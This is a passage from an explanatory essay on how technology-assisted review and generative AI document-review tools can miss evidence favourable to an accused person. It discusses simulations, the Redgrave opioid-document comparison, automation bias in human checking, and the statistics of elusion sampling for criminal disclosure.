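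Spotlight on Corruption notes that in April 2024 the inspectorate described the SFO's arrangements as a "robust system with sufficient checks". The terms that HMCPSI (2026) set for a follow-up inspection cover the independent review of disclosure before and after charge, and include interviews with staff who had dealt with container files. But the inspectors planned not to request documents or examine case files, so the inspection can establish whether the SFO has introduced better checks, but not whether documents are still missing.

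The defendants in these cases had specialist lawyers and years in which to ask questions, but someone charged with murder may have neither. Although the SFO's cases carry prison sentences and are not direct evidence about capital trials, the same two faults could arise wherever police search seized data.

### A simulated search for favourable evidence

Hartline and colleagues tested whether continuous active learning (CAL), in which software learns from each label a reviewer gives, can miss evidence that favours the accused even when the software works as designed. They suspected it could, because incriminating documents often resemble one another. Emails between conspirators may share a code word, a few names and a narrow range of dates. An alibi, evidence that someone else committed the crime and a witness's old grudge may have nothing in common with those emails or with each other.

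The data were invented so that the location of every favourable document would be known exactly. Each document is a point on a two-dimensional chart, with similar documents close together. In the easiest set, 500 incriminating documents cluster around the point (1, 4), 100 favourable ones around (−4, −5) and 1,000 irrelevant ones around (4, −4).

The basic program is a linear classifier, which draws one straight line across the chart and treats documents on one side as positive and those on the other as negative. The search starts with a simulated reviewer labeling a random batch. The CAL loop then runs as usual, and the program redraws its line after each round. The loop ends when several rounds have produced no new positives.

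Suppose the reviewer labels only incriminating documents positive. The program then places its line between the incriminating cluster at the top of the chart and everything below it, including all the favourable documents. Any favourable document the reviewer opens enters the training set as a negative, which trains the program to rank similar documents lower. The reviewer works through the incriminating documents and stops when irrelevant ones start to appear. The search has gone perfectly by the prosecution's measure, because it has found the incriminating documents with little wasted reading.

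The published article contains eleven simulations on four sets of data. In the "mixed" set below, one line can separate either useful cluster from the irrelevant documents, but no single line can separate both. In the "spread out" set, the favourable documents form three separate clusters.

| Favourable documents | How the search ran | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| 100, easy to separate | One search, only incriminating documents labelled positive | Not found |
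| 100, easy to separate | One search, both kinds labelled positive | Found, more slowly than the incriminating ones |
| 10, rare | One search, both kinds labelled positive | Not found |
| 10, rare | Two separate searches | Found once a random draw produced the first |
| 100, mixed | One search, both kinds labelled positive | Found late, after much irrelevant reading |
| 100, mixed | One search, several lines combined | Found early, but with much irrelevant reading |
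| 100, mixed | Two separate searches | Found before the incriminating ones |
| 100, mixed | One search, curved boundary | Found, much as in the easy set |
| 100, spread out | Two separate searches | Some missed, unless the reviewer read many irrelevant documents |
| 100, spread out | One search, several lines combined | Found, after a stretch with little progress |
| 100, spread out | One search, curved boundary | Found, much as in the easy set |

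### What changed the result

On the easy data, labelling favourable documents as positive took the search from finding none of them to finding them with little wasted effort. The documents, the program and the reading method stayed the same. The search still found favourable documents more slowly than incriminating ones, which outnumbered them five to one, so a reviewer who stopped too early would miss mostly favourable documents.

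Correct labelling did not help when favourable documents were very rare. If 10 of 1,600 documents were favourable, a random first batch of 50 would contain none of them about 73% of the time. The program then has no favourable example to learn from, so it concentrates on the incriminating cluster, and the search stops when that cluster runs out.

Running two separate searches fixes this, because the search for evidence favourable to the accused has its own training labels and stopping point, so it doesn't end just because the prosecution has found what it wanted. That search still needs a first example. In the simulation, a random draw eventually supplied one. A prosecutor searching a real phone could avoid the wait by starting with a made-up message such as "couldn't see his face, too dark".

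Separate searches also worked better on the mixed data. A combined search had to capture two clusters with a single line, despite the irrelevant documents between them, so it found the incriminating documents well before the favourable ones. The reviewer then had to either stop early or read a lot of irrelevant material. Separate searches, each with its own line, found both kinds about equally well and finished the smaller, favourable set first.

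Hartline and colleagues had the two classifiers share a single reading queue so that they could compare two searches with one on the same chart. Each classifier starts with a weight of 1. The chance that the incriminating classifier chooses the next document is W<sub>P</sub> / (W<sub>P</sub> + W<sub>D</sub>), where W<sub>P</sub> is its weight and W<sub>D</sub> is the favourable classifier's weight. Whenever a classifier picks a document that the reviewer labels negative, the program multiplies that classifier's weight by e<sup>−η</sup>, where η is a number between 0 and 1. If η is 0.1, ten bad picks by one classifier and none by the other cut the first classifier's share of the picks from 50% to about 27%. The reviewer therefore spends more time on whichever search is still producing results. An office that ran two ordinary searches would not need this arrangement, but it would have to decide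 separately when to stop each one.

The researchers also tried more flexible classifiers. One method, multicalibration, uses a series of straight lines to divide the documents into groups, then calculates the share of labelled documents in each group that are positive. The reviewer reads from the groups with the highest shares first. Two distant clusters can both rank highly because no single line has to capture both. Hartline and colleagues prove that if a line can separate each positive cluster from the irrelevant documents, the method can sort the labelled documents with an error as small as its designer chooses. They expect a similar result for unread documents when there are enough labels, but they don't prove it.

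In the simulations, multicalibration found the favourable documents but required reading more irrelevant ones. On the mixed data, it found the favourable documents before the incriminating ones, according to the main text. A chart caption gives the opposite order, but the article's general discussion agrees with the main text. On the spread-out data, discovery of favourable documents levelled off for a time, and a reviewer could easily have thought there were none left. Running multicalibration separately for each kind of document removed this pause.

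A support vector machine, an older and widely used method, did as well on both difficult sets as the basic program did on the easy one. It maps the data into more dimensions, where a flat boundary can separate clusters that no straight line could separate on the original chart. This result weakens the case for multicalibration in particular, since many offices may already have software flexible enough to handle such data. That software would not correct the errors of a reviewer who labels only incriminating documents positive.

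### The recommendation and its limits

Hartline and colleagues recommend that prosecutors run TAR separately for incriminating and favourable evidence, and that offices choose flexible classifiers when they buy software. American investigators sometimes copy more data than their warrant covers. In 2003, for example, Army investigators copied an accounting firm's hard drives, including the records of many clients who were not under suspicion, and took about a year to separate the files they were entitled to search. The Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, may prevent prosecutors from going back through the remaining files for favourable evidence. The researchers argue that in such cases reviewers should at least label favourable documents positive while they separate the files, so that the program brings up more of them.

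The simulations by Hartline and colleagues show that this kind of loss can happen, but they used no documents from real cases or commercial software and do not estimate how often it happens in practice. Real programs measure far more than two features of a document, which may make favourable documents easier to separate. The researchers accept that separate searches and multicalibration will bring limited benefit if so. They are more confident about the dangers of labelling only incriminating documents positive and of having very few favourable ones, because neither danger depends much on the shape of the data.

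They also left out favourable documents that closely resemble incriminating ones, reasoning that software is unlikely to miss those. For example, a search for incriminating evidence would probably have found Boblit's statement, because it also implicated Brady.

The simulated reviewer also recognises every favourable document. Running two searches does not help if a real officer reads "I never really saw his face" and labels the document negative both times.

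The article deals with CAL, which it expected generative AI to supplement rather than replace. Programs such as aiR for Review label each document separately against written instructions, so they do not stop early when the incriminating documents run out. But if the instructions cover only evidence against the accused, the program may reject most of the evidence in his favour. A second set of instructions, written with the defence in mind, would be the equivalent of a separate search.

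The researchers argue that separate searches require few resources and that prosecutors should adopt them without waiting for better data. That seems right for the first extra search, but their results on the spread-out data suggest that one may not be enough, because "favourable" can cover several unrelated kinds of evidence. In the stabbing case, an officer might need one search for doubts about identification, another for signs that someone else had a motive and a third for messages placing the accused elsewhere. Each search needs a starting example and someone to read the results, and the officer has to think of the possible defence before starting it.

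## What changes when a person checks each label

A separate search for favourable evidence gives a reader more documents, but it helps the accused only if the reader recognises their value. The most detailed recent measurements of what readers add and remove come from a comparison from civil litigation that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026.

### The Redgrave comparison

Redgrave's lawyers took 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid-industry papers and compared two ways of finding the responsive ones, meaning those covered by the other side's request. Keeling's *Results Are In* explains that a responsive document had to contain evidence of compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for federal requirements, not just mention opioids or sales.

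One method used aiR for Review, the generative program, with instructions written by a lawyer. In the other, 24 contract lawyers read documents in an order chosen by active-learning software and decided which were responsive. Cimplifi, which ran this human review, reports in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that the reviewers did not know they were part of a study.

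An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the generative program's answers. He marked 73 as responsive, and Redgrave scored both methods against his labels. The 95% confidence intervals, in brackets, are wide because the sample contained so few responsive documents.

| | Generative program | Reviewers with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
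| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Share of rejected documents that were responsive | 1% | 3% |
| Lawyers' time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

Relativity sells both programs, and Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, a download page for the study, advertises the 98% saving in hours.

Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and concluded that the two recall figures are not comparable. The 64.4% counts only documents that the active-learning software put forward and a reviewer then accepted, while the 87.7% counts everything the generative program selected, unchecked. The expert, the reviewers and the lawyer who wrote the instructions also had different ideas of what "responsive" meant, so part of the gap may only reflect whose idea was closest to the expert's. The generative program also selected about 224 of the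 1,000 sampled documents, against about 120 for the reviewers, so some of its recall came from selecting more documents, which also produced more false alarms.

Without the human check, the ranking of the two methods reverses. The active-learning software presented 97.2% of the responsive documents to the reviewers, compared with the generative program's 87.7%. But reaching 97.2% meant presenting 34,409 documents, more than three-quarters of the collection, and Cormack and Grossman accept that the cost of reviewing them would most likely make this approach disproportionate.

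### What a human veto removes

Cormack and Grossman also calculated the generative program's recall if the reviewers had the final say over its selections. It fell from 87.7% to 59.5%, slightly below the 64.4% for the other method. The reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, or about 25 of the 73. If those reviewers must approve every selection, no software can exceed 66% recall.

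The reviewers labeled documents for the other half of the comparison without seeing what the generative program had selected or why. Cormack and Grossman later counted the documents that both the reviewers and the program had marked responsive, so no reviewer vetoed any of the program's labels. A reviewer who had read the program's explanation might have rejected fewer of its correct selections or accepted more of its mistakes. The 59.5% therefore estimates the effect of a veto by people who label independently, which is not how most offices would use one.

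The review team's own quality check did not reveal the problem. Cameron reports that the team used the standard method of sampling the documents it had set aside, and estimated that it had found 100% of the responsive material. That check could not detect documents that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected. A prosecutor who tests only the software could also miss documents that human reviewers wrongly rejected.

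*Humans Against the Machines* (Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2021) describes an older case in which reviewers did veto some of a program's selections. In this legal matter, called Project A, a company handed over nearly four million documents. Lawyers read the documents that a technology-assisted review (TAR) program had selected, and experts later relabelled a random 1,602 of them without seeing the lawyers' decisions.

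| | Experts: responsive | Experts: not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers accepted | 1,190 | 194 | 1,384 |
| Lawyers rejected | 57 | 161 | 218 |
| Total | 1,247 | 355 | 1,602 |

Before the lawyers read anything, precision was 77.8% (1,247 of 1,602 documents). Their veto raised it to 86.0% (1,190 of 1,384). Recall fell from an assumed 75% to 71.6% because the lawyers threw out 57 responsive documents along with 161 irrelevant ones.

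These are corrected figures. The original article claimed a precision of 96.4%, which Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, showed to be impossible. Their title quotes the claim they dispute. The two sides still disagree about whether the result favours human review, but precision rises and recall falls in both sets of figures.

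Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the label. The lawyers removed nearly three irrelevant documents for every responsive one they lost. A company that wants to keep irrelevant and possibly sensitive papers from an opponent would accept that. If the label were "favourable to the accused", the 161 irrelevant documents would have taken the defence perhaps a day or two to read, while any of the 57 lost documents might have been the eyewitness's message.

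The veto also removed far fewer of the documents that experts accepted in Project A (under 5%) than in the Redgrave data (34%). One likely reason is that the Redgrave test required a legal judgment about each document. Another is that most of the documents the Project A lawyers read were responsive, so they had less reason to expect a false alarm. Deciding what is favourable to the accused is also a legal judgment, and favourable documents are usually rare, so I expect the loss in criminal cases to be closer to Redgrave's, although nobody seems to have measured it.

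Under English law, the prosecutor already decides whether each scheduled item meets the disclosure test, so a program that flags documents favourable to the defence can only make suggestions. Rejecting a document does less damage if it stays on the non-sensitive schedule than if a disclosure officer overrules the program on relevance and never lists it.

Project A also recovered some lost documents through a simple rule. The company generally handed over the attachments of any selected email, and the email belonging to any selected attachment, even when the program had scored them low. Keeling and colleagues estimate that the complete handover reached 92.7% recall, which they attribute partly to this rule and partly to differences between their samples. The equivalent for phone messages would be to keep the ones just before and after each selected message.

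### When either label is enough

Suppose instead that a person reads every document, and a document is selected if either the person or the program accepts it. If we assume that the person and the program make mistakes independently, we can use the Redgrave figures to compare this rule with a veto.

Under a veto, a responsive document is kept only if both the program and the reviewers accept it. The program accepts 87.7% of responsive documents and the reviewers accept 66%, so recall is 0.877 × 0.66, or about 58%. When either label is enough, a responsive document is lost only if both reject it. The program rejects 12.3% and the reviewers 34%, so about 4% are lost (0.123 × 0.34) and recall is about 96%. Both calculations use the same acceptance rates and differ only in the rule for combining the labels.

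Human reviewers' mistakes are correlated with the language model's, partly because some documents are hard for both. A message that says "I never really saw his face", shown without its time or the surrounding messages, could easily mislead both an officer and a model. Lawyers also tend to write the model's instructions from the same guidance they give their reviewers, so an omission in the guidance affects both.

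In the reanalysis, the program's 87.7% and the reviewers' 66% each include the 59.5% that both accepted. If we count that overlap only once, the program, the reviewers or both accepted about 94%.

| Rule | Recall if errors were independent | Recall implied by the Redgrave data |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 88% | 88% |
| Reviewers alone, reading everything | 66% | 66% |
| Both must accept | 58% | 59.5% |
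| Either is enough | 96% | 94% |

In the sample of 73, that means the program and the reviewers both missed about four documents, when we would expect three if their errors were independent. The difference of one could be chance. Shared errors make a veto look less harmful and a second reading look less useful. If the reviewers had rejected all nine documents that the program missed, accepting either label would have given 87.7%, no better than the program alone, and a veto would have given 66%.

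Accepting either label also combines both sides' false alarms, and people must be paid to read the documents. It costs less to have reviewers check only what the program rejected. In the Redgrave sample, the program rejected about 776 documents, nine of them responsive, and the reviewers had accepted about five of those nine. They would have read roughly 160 documents for each one they recovered. At one and a half to two minutes a document, a rough rate estimated from the Redgrave hours, each recovery would take four or five hours. Few companies would pay for that in a commercial dispute, but it is not a large sum in a murder trial, particularly as text messages are much quicker to read than company papers.

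### How much reviewers disagree

So far I have treated the expert's labels as correct, which favours him. The reviewers rejected 34% of the documents he accepted, and he rejected 61% of the documents they accepted. Cormack and Grossman summarise such disagreements by dividing the number of documents both people select by the number at least one of them selects. The result is 1 if they select the same documents and 0 if they have none in common. The expert and the reviewers agreed on about 48 of the roughly 149 documents that either selected, which gives 0.32.

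That is fairly ordinary. Cormack and Grossman set it beside figures from earlier studies:

| Who labelled the same documents | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Redgrave's expert and its reviewers | 0.32 |
| Redgrave's expert and the generative program, counting marginal documents | 0.28 |
| Redgrave's expert and the generative program, excluding them | 0.42 |
| Retired analysts, two comparisons | 0.30 and 0.35 |
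| The original review for a US Department of Justice request and two later teams | 0.16 and 0.16 |
| One archivist on two occasions, three kinds of label | 0.60 to 0.81 |

Even the archivist's own labels were not fully consistent. So a reported recall of 88% means 88% of the documents that one person judged responsive when he read the sample. The 1,600-document comparison by Keeling and colleagues also scored the program against human labels, so any disagreement counted against the program, even if the program was right.

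Redgrave tested its expert's consistency only on documents that he had rejected and the program had selected. After finishing his review, he reread 151 such documents, this time with the program's reasons and quotations in front of him, and changed ten to responsive. Cameron adds that the expert moved six more to "borderline", and notes that if the ten changes were right, his first reading had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%.

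Nobody asked the expert to reconsider documents that he had accepted and the program had rejected, so the exercise could only improve the program's score. Cameron calls the expert's label changes an example of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. I don't think the evidence settles that. The expert kept his original label for 135 of the 151 documents, so he did not simply defer to the program, and no second expert reviewed the other 16 to decide whether his changes were correct.

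In England and Wales, disagreement between reviewers is a reason to disclose a document if either of them labels it as helpful to the accused. If one careful lawyer thinks the eyewitness's message helps the accused, that is some evidence that it might reasonably be considered capable of helping, which is all the 1996 Act requires, even if a second lawyer disagrees. If any reviewer can veto disclosure, the defence gets the document only when everyone agrees. The argument for disclosure is weaker under the more demanding American test.

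### When reviewers can see the machine's label

An officer checking labels on a phone will normally see the program's answer next to each message, which could sway the officer's own judgment. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists controlled experiments in which professional judges, despite their legal training, showed anchoring, where an initial suggestion pulls later judgments towards it, and confirmation bias, where people favour evidence for what they already believe.

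The general research was discouraging even before the current generation of models. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did better, on average, than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. In his 2022 article *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. He thought that requiring it could make matters worse by making faulty software look respectable.

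A recent experiment with law students had better results. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles, where a court can rule for the company claiming the money if the alleged debtor does not respond. Before the court does so, someone has to check that the file meets seven legal requirements, such as proof of who owns the debt. The researchers randomly assigned 66 students to make these checks with or without a language model's recommendations. Each recommendation came with an explanation, quotations from the file and a link to the page.

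Averaged across the requirements, students who saw the model's recommendations were right about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for students who didn't, and they worked 26% faster. They were also slightly more accurate than the model alone on six of the seven requirements, though this could be due to chance. They caught most of the model's mistakes but followed some wrong recommendations on questions that students without the model had answered correctly. Overall, the recommendations helped more often than they hurt.

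For our purposes, the number of defective cases the students found matters more than their overall accuracy, because defects, like favourable documents, were uncommon and missing one was a serious error. The results are mixed and the numbers are small. Of 18 cases in which the company had asked for more than its original claim allowed, students found 17 with the model and 11 without it. Of 19 problems with the debtor's address, they found 12 with the model and 13 without it. They found three of six gaps in the record of who owned the debt, with or without the model.

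The students also had better conditions than many real reviewers. They had a checklist and up to ten minutes a case, whereas the court's lawyers average about four. In a sample of 92 real requests, the researchers found six with defects that should have prevented judgment, and the court had rejected none. The court staff had no AI to defer to, but a person can also approve everything because there is too much to read. An officer with 40,000 messages is in a similar position.

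Another obstacle to applying these results to a rejected set is that when a program labels a message "not relevant", there is no passage to quote. A quotation lets a reader quickly confirm that something is in a document. Without one, the officer can check the label only by reading the message and thinking about the case.

### Which mistakes people catch

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, looked more closely at how people check suggested labels. They showed each of 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas emissions figure, supposedly from an AI, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew the location and type of every error.

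Workers caught 82% of errors in which the digits were wrong and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, they caught only 31%. Another table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction, and only 21% of workers handled it properly.

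Mislabelling the eyewitness's message is much more like breaking a rule than mistyping a digit. An officer who sees "I never really saw his face" labelled "not relevant" will notice the error only if they know who wrote the message and that identification may be in dispute. The percentages should not be applied to disclosure officers, since an experienced officer knows more about disclosure than an online worker knows about emissions accounting. But an officer who has been told only that the accused "did it" may not have much of an advantage.

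The experiment doesn't show how much of this was automation bias, because every worker saw a suggestion and they might have done equally badly without one. But one result suggests that trust played a part. Workers who had earlier reported more favourable views of AI accepted more wrong figures, while sceptical workers were more accurate overall. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, but that fault is tolerable when reviewing documents a program has labelled "not relevant", because it mostly leads to extra reading.

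Beck and colleagues also mention earlier research in which people who corrected machine suggestions made errors that were more systematic and less random than those of people who labelled from scratch. If this holds for legal documents, it is bad for the accused, because five messages doubting the identification give little protection if the program rejects them all for the same reason and the officer accepts that reason each time. It also means that two officers who agree after seeing the same suggestion have not given independent opinions.

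### Designs that may reduce automation bias

The most direct remedy is to have people label a document before they see the machine's answer. It preserves their independence, which is what made the 94% in the Redgrave data possible, and it leaves a record of what they thought beforehand. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, shows how to use such a record. It counts the cases in which a participant's independent estimate was right, the AI's was wrong and the participant's estimate with AI help was also wrong. It also measures how far the advice moved each person:

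reliance = |final − own| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

If someone estimates 20%, is then told 40% and settles on 35%, they have moved 15 of the 20 points toward the figure they were told, so their reliance is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. With yes-or-no labels, an office could instead count how often officers switched from a correct label to a wrong one.

Without records of how a person reviewed the labels, automation bias is very hard to prove. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), which examines the European Union's rules on human oversight, says that one decision will rarely be enough to prove it and that expert evidence about the conditions of review may be more practical. A defence lawyer who finds a single wrongly rejected message after a conviction cannot tell whether the officer made the mistake independently or deferred to the program. A log showing that the officer accepted 9,990 of 10,000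 labels, at two seconds each, would make it much easier to argue that the officer deferred.

Labelling first saves no reading time. One compromise is to do it for part of the material, then send only the documents on which the person and the program disagree to a second lawyer, who is not told which label is the program's. Redgrave's rereading of 151 documents was half of such a procedure. Cameron proposes the other half, checking disagreements in both directions and putting an independent expert above the first. The second lawyer would still not see documents that both the person and the program reject.

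If people must see some of the program's output, showing them evidence rather than a conclusion may help. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, while evidence they could check made them less likely to. They also describe an experiment with 206 law students reading legal complaints. Highlighting passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries improved neither time nor quality. Highlighting every phrase about what the eyewitness could see, without labelling the message, would at least make the officer read it.

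Beck and colleagues offered half their workers a bonus for being in the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference. They also required half the workers to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. Those workers made fewer corrections and let more errors through, but they also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy did not fall. An officer faces a similar incentive, because changing "not relevant" to "relevant" may mean writing a schedule entry, while accepting the label takes one click. For favourable evidence, missing more documents in exchange for fewer needless entries is a worse result even if accuracy stays the same, because a missed document matters more than a needless entry. An office could reduce the incentive by letting officers restore a document with one click and having someone else write the entry.

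Reviewers can instead use their limited time to read the documents whose AI-assigned labels are least certain. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues, 2025) measures certainty by subtracting the probability of a language model's second-choice label from that of its first choice. If a model gives a message a 55% chance of being irrelevant and a 45% chance of being relevant, the margin is 10 points, and a person reads that message before one with a margin of 90. Because models often overestimate or underestimate relevance, the method uses each human label to correct the probabilities and then recalculates the margins. In tests on four public research collections, it outperformed the alternatives for almost every amount of human reading tested.

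Reviewing the documents with the smallest margins first is an efficient way to use a small budget, but it works only if the model is less confident about the documents it gets wrong. If the model wrongly labels "I never really saw his face" as being about a bad date, with 97% confidence, the message has a margin of 94 points and goes to the back of the queue. The human labels might eventually show that the model is overconfident about short messages, but only if reviewers happen to read a few that it labeled with high confidence.

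## Checking the labels by sample

An office that doesn't read every document usually checks a random sample instead. A random sample, unlike a queue sorted by uncertainty, gives a document with a confidently wrong label the same chance of being checked as any other. A person labels the sampled documents without seeing the machine's labels, and the office uses the differences to estimate how many mistakes the rest contain.

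### Estimating recall, precision and elusion

If the sample comes from the whole collection, recall and precision are simple fractions:

recall ≈ favourable documents in the sample that the software selected ÷ all favourable documents in the sample

precision ≈ favourable documents in the sample that the software selected ÷ all documents in the sample that the software selected

Lawyers also use the elusion rate, the share of the rejected set that the software should have selected. An elusion test estimates it from a sample of rejected documents only:

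elusion rate ≈ favourable documents in the sample of rejected documents ÷ size of that sample

In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, the software rejected 940, and 10 of those were favourable. The elusion rate is 10 out of 940, or about 1.1%, while recall is 80%. A team that samples the selected and rejected sets separately can work out recall from the two results:

recall ≈ (precision × documents selected) ÷ (precision × documents selected + elusion rate × documents rejected)

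For the example, that gives 40 ÷ (40 + 10), which is 80% again.

Checking only the selected documents cannot replace the elusion test, however many of them a person reads. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing two cases, one in which none of the rejected documents is favourable and one in which all of them are. Someone who reads only the selected documents sees the same thing in both cases, so they cannot rule out the second.

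Any estimate from a sample has a margin of error, usually given as a 95% confidence interval. If a team drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For recall, the width of the interval depends mainly on how many favourable documents the sample contains. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that estimating recall to within five percentage points requires a sample with 385 responsive documents, not 385 documents in total, as lawyers often assume when they quote that number. If 1% of a million documents are favourable, a person would have to read about 38,500 to find that many.

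### Who should label the sample

The formulas treat the person's labels as correct. If that person recognises only two-thirds of the favourable documents, the true elusion rate is 1.5 times the estimate. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend lawyers who know the subject, and their worked example uses senior lawyers who took no part in the original review. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) argues that a recall estimate is valid only if the labels behind it are independent of the review. In litigation the labels often aren't independent, because the same people's decisions train the software, determine when it stops and test it.

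The administrators of a collapsed Irish insurance company ran an unusually expensive test of this during a lawsuit over the collapse, spending about €3 million on testing. They had more than 300 million documents to search. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues (2024) report that pairs of experienced barristers reviewed documents in ten categories. For a leading commercial program, the team ran each elusion test twice, once with the pair who had done the review and once with a different pair. In six categories, the team also calculated recall more fully, counting relevant documents that either of two programs had found, that reviewers had mislabelled or that nobody had reviewed.

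| Category | Recall by the fuller method | Elusion test, same pair | Elusion test, different pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |

The original pair's elusion test gave a higher recall estimate than the fuller method in five of the six categories. Using a different pair did not reliably help. In category 10, which had no fuller comparison, estimated recall was 89% using one pair's labels and 15% using the other's. In category 6, the request was so vague that both pairs could justify marking almost every sampled document irrelevant, and estimated recall was 98% and 100%.

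Every relevant document found in an elusion sample lowers the reported recall. Harbison and colleagues argue that reviewers therefore apply a stricter standard of relevance there than they did in the review, perhaps without noticing. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, since the pairs may have disagreed about what was relevant. Grossman and Cormack also built the rival program in the comparison, but that cannot explain why two pairs of barristers got such different results with the same commercial software. A disclosure officer would have a similar incentive to be strict, because each favourable message in the sample is evidence that the search failed and means more work.

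Hiding the machine's label is also difficult, because an officer who knows that the whole sample comes from the rejected set knows the label of every document in it. Mixing in documents the machine selected solves this. Cormack and colleagues propose building blind labelling into the review itself, which an office could do by adding rejected messages, unmarked, to the officer's ordinary reading queue.

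Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend a second pass, in which the labellers see the original labels, reconsider the conflicts and log any changes. That is reasonable for a sample of the whole collection, where labellers may disagree with the software's acceptances as well as its rejections. In a sample of rejected documents, every conflict is a document that the labeller thought the software had wrongly rejected, so any change made in the second pass can only improve the software's score. An office that allows a second pass should also report the result from the first.

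### How a low elusion rate can hide poor recall

The elusion rate measures missed documents against the rejected set, which is usually enormous, while recall measures them against all the favourable documents, of which there may be few. Suppose the software selects 100,000 documents out of a million and rejects 900,000, with an elusion rate of 0.2%. It has then missed 1,800 favourable documents, and recall depends on how many it found:

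| Favourable documents found | Favourable documents missed | Elusion rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,800 | 0.2% | 97% |
| 5,000 | 1,800 | 0.2% | 74% |
| 500 | 1,800 | 0.2% | 22% |
| 50 | 1,800 | 0.2% | 3% |

In all four rows, a prosecutor could truthfully tell the court that the software was right about 99.8% of the documents it rejected. In the last row, the software missed 36 favourable documents for each one it found.

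Sampling error makes this worse. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are responsive, and the software rejects 491,500. A sample of 1,500 rejected documents contains ten responsive ones, an elusion rate of 0.67%. Estimated recall is 67%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 83%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the total of 10,000 as exact, though it was also estimated from a sample. Ahmadia and colleagues say a validation report should explain that the interval is wide because responsive documents are rare, not because the method is faulty. That is fair to the team that did the work, but if recall were 41%, the other side would still be missing about 5,900 responsive documents.

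### Looking for one document among 900,000

Suppose the elusion test has the best possible result. The software has rejected 900,000 documents, a careful lawyer reads a random 1,500 of them, and none is favourable.

If the true elusion rate is p, the chance that all 1,500 documents are correctly rejected is about (1 − p)<sup>1500</sup>. The 95% upper bound is 0.1995%, the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives about the same bound by dividing 3 by the sample size (3 ÷ 1,500 = 0.2%). Since 0.2% of 900,000 is 1,800, a sample with no errors is still compatible with about 1,800 missed documents. If the lawyer would have recognised only two-thirds of the favourable documents, the figure rises to about 2,700.

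That may be good enough in a commercial dispute, provided the software found many more documents than that, but a single message can decide a murder trial. The chance that the sample included any particular document was 1,500 ÷ 900,000, or about 0.17%. If 20 documents could each have changed the outcome, the chance of drawing at least one was 1 − (1 − 0.00167)<sup>20</sup>, or about 3%. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the rejected set contained a single decisive message should lower that estimate only to 49.96% after the perfect test.

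A larger sample helps only slowly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a formula for how many rejected documents a person must read, finding none that is favourable, to be 95% confident that fewer than m remain: N(1 − 0.05<sup>1/m</sup>), where N is the size of the rejected set. For 900,000 documents:

| To rule out this many missed documents or more | Documents to read, with no misses found |
|---|---|
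| 1,800 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 26,600 |
| 20 | 125,000 |
| 5 | 406,000 |
| 1 | 855,000 |

So ruling out a single missed document takes almost as much reading as checking everything. They also prove that no plan can do much better, even if the reader chooses what to read next based on what has already been found. A collection with no missed documents looks the same as an otherwise identical one with m favourable documents hidden at random among the rejected ones until a reader opens one of the m. The reader therefore has to go on until a hidden document would probably have turned up. At 95% confidence, a plan that always passes a clean collection needs at least 0.95 × N ÷ m readings on average. For a single missed document, that is 855,000 readings, the same as with the simple method.

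This arithmetic doesn't depend on the kind of case, so it applies to a capital trial just as it does to civil litigation. But the proof concerns guarantees that hold wherever the missed documents are. An officer with good reason to expect them in a particular place can do better by looking there.

### Sampling where favourable evidence is likely

In stratified sampling, the office divides the documents into groups and samples each group separately. Ahmadia and colleagues think a simple random sample is enough for most civil cases and reserve stratification for high-stakes cases with specific reasons to expect the groups to differ. A stabbing case that depends on an eyewitness is one such case.

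Suppose 6,000 of the 900,000 rejected documents are messages that the eyewitness sent or received in the week after the attack. If the lawyer takes 1,000 of the 1,500 sampled documents from this group, the chance of reading a decisive message in the group rises from 1 in 600 to 1 in 6. Reading all 6,000 messages would make the chance 100% and would take less than 17 hours at ten seconds each.

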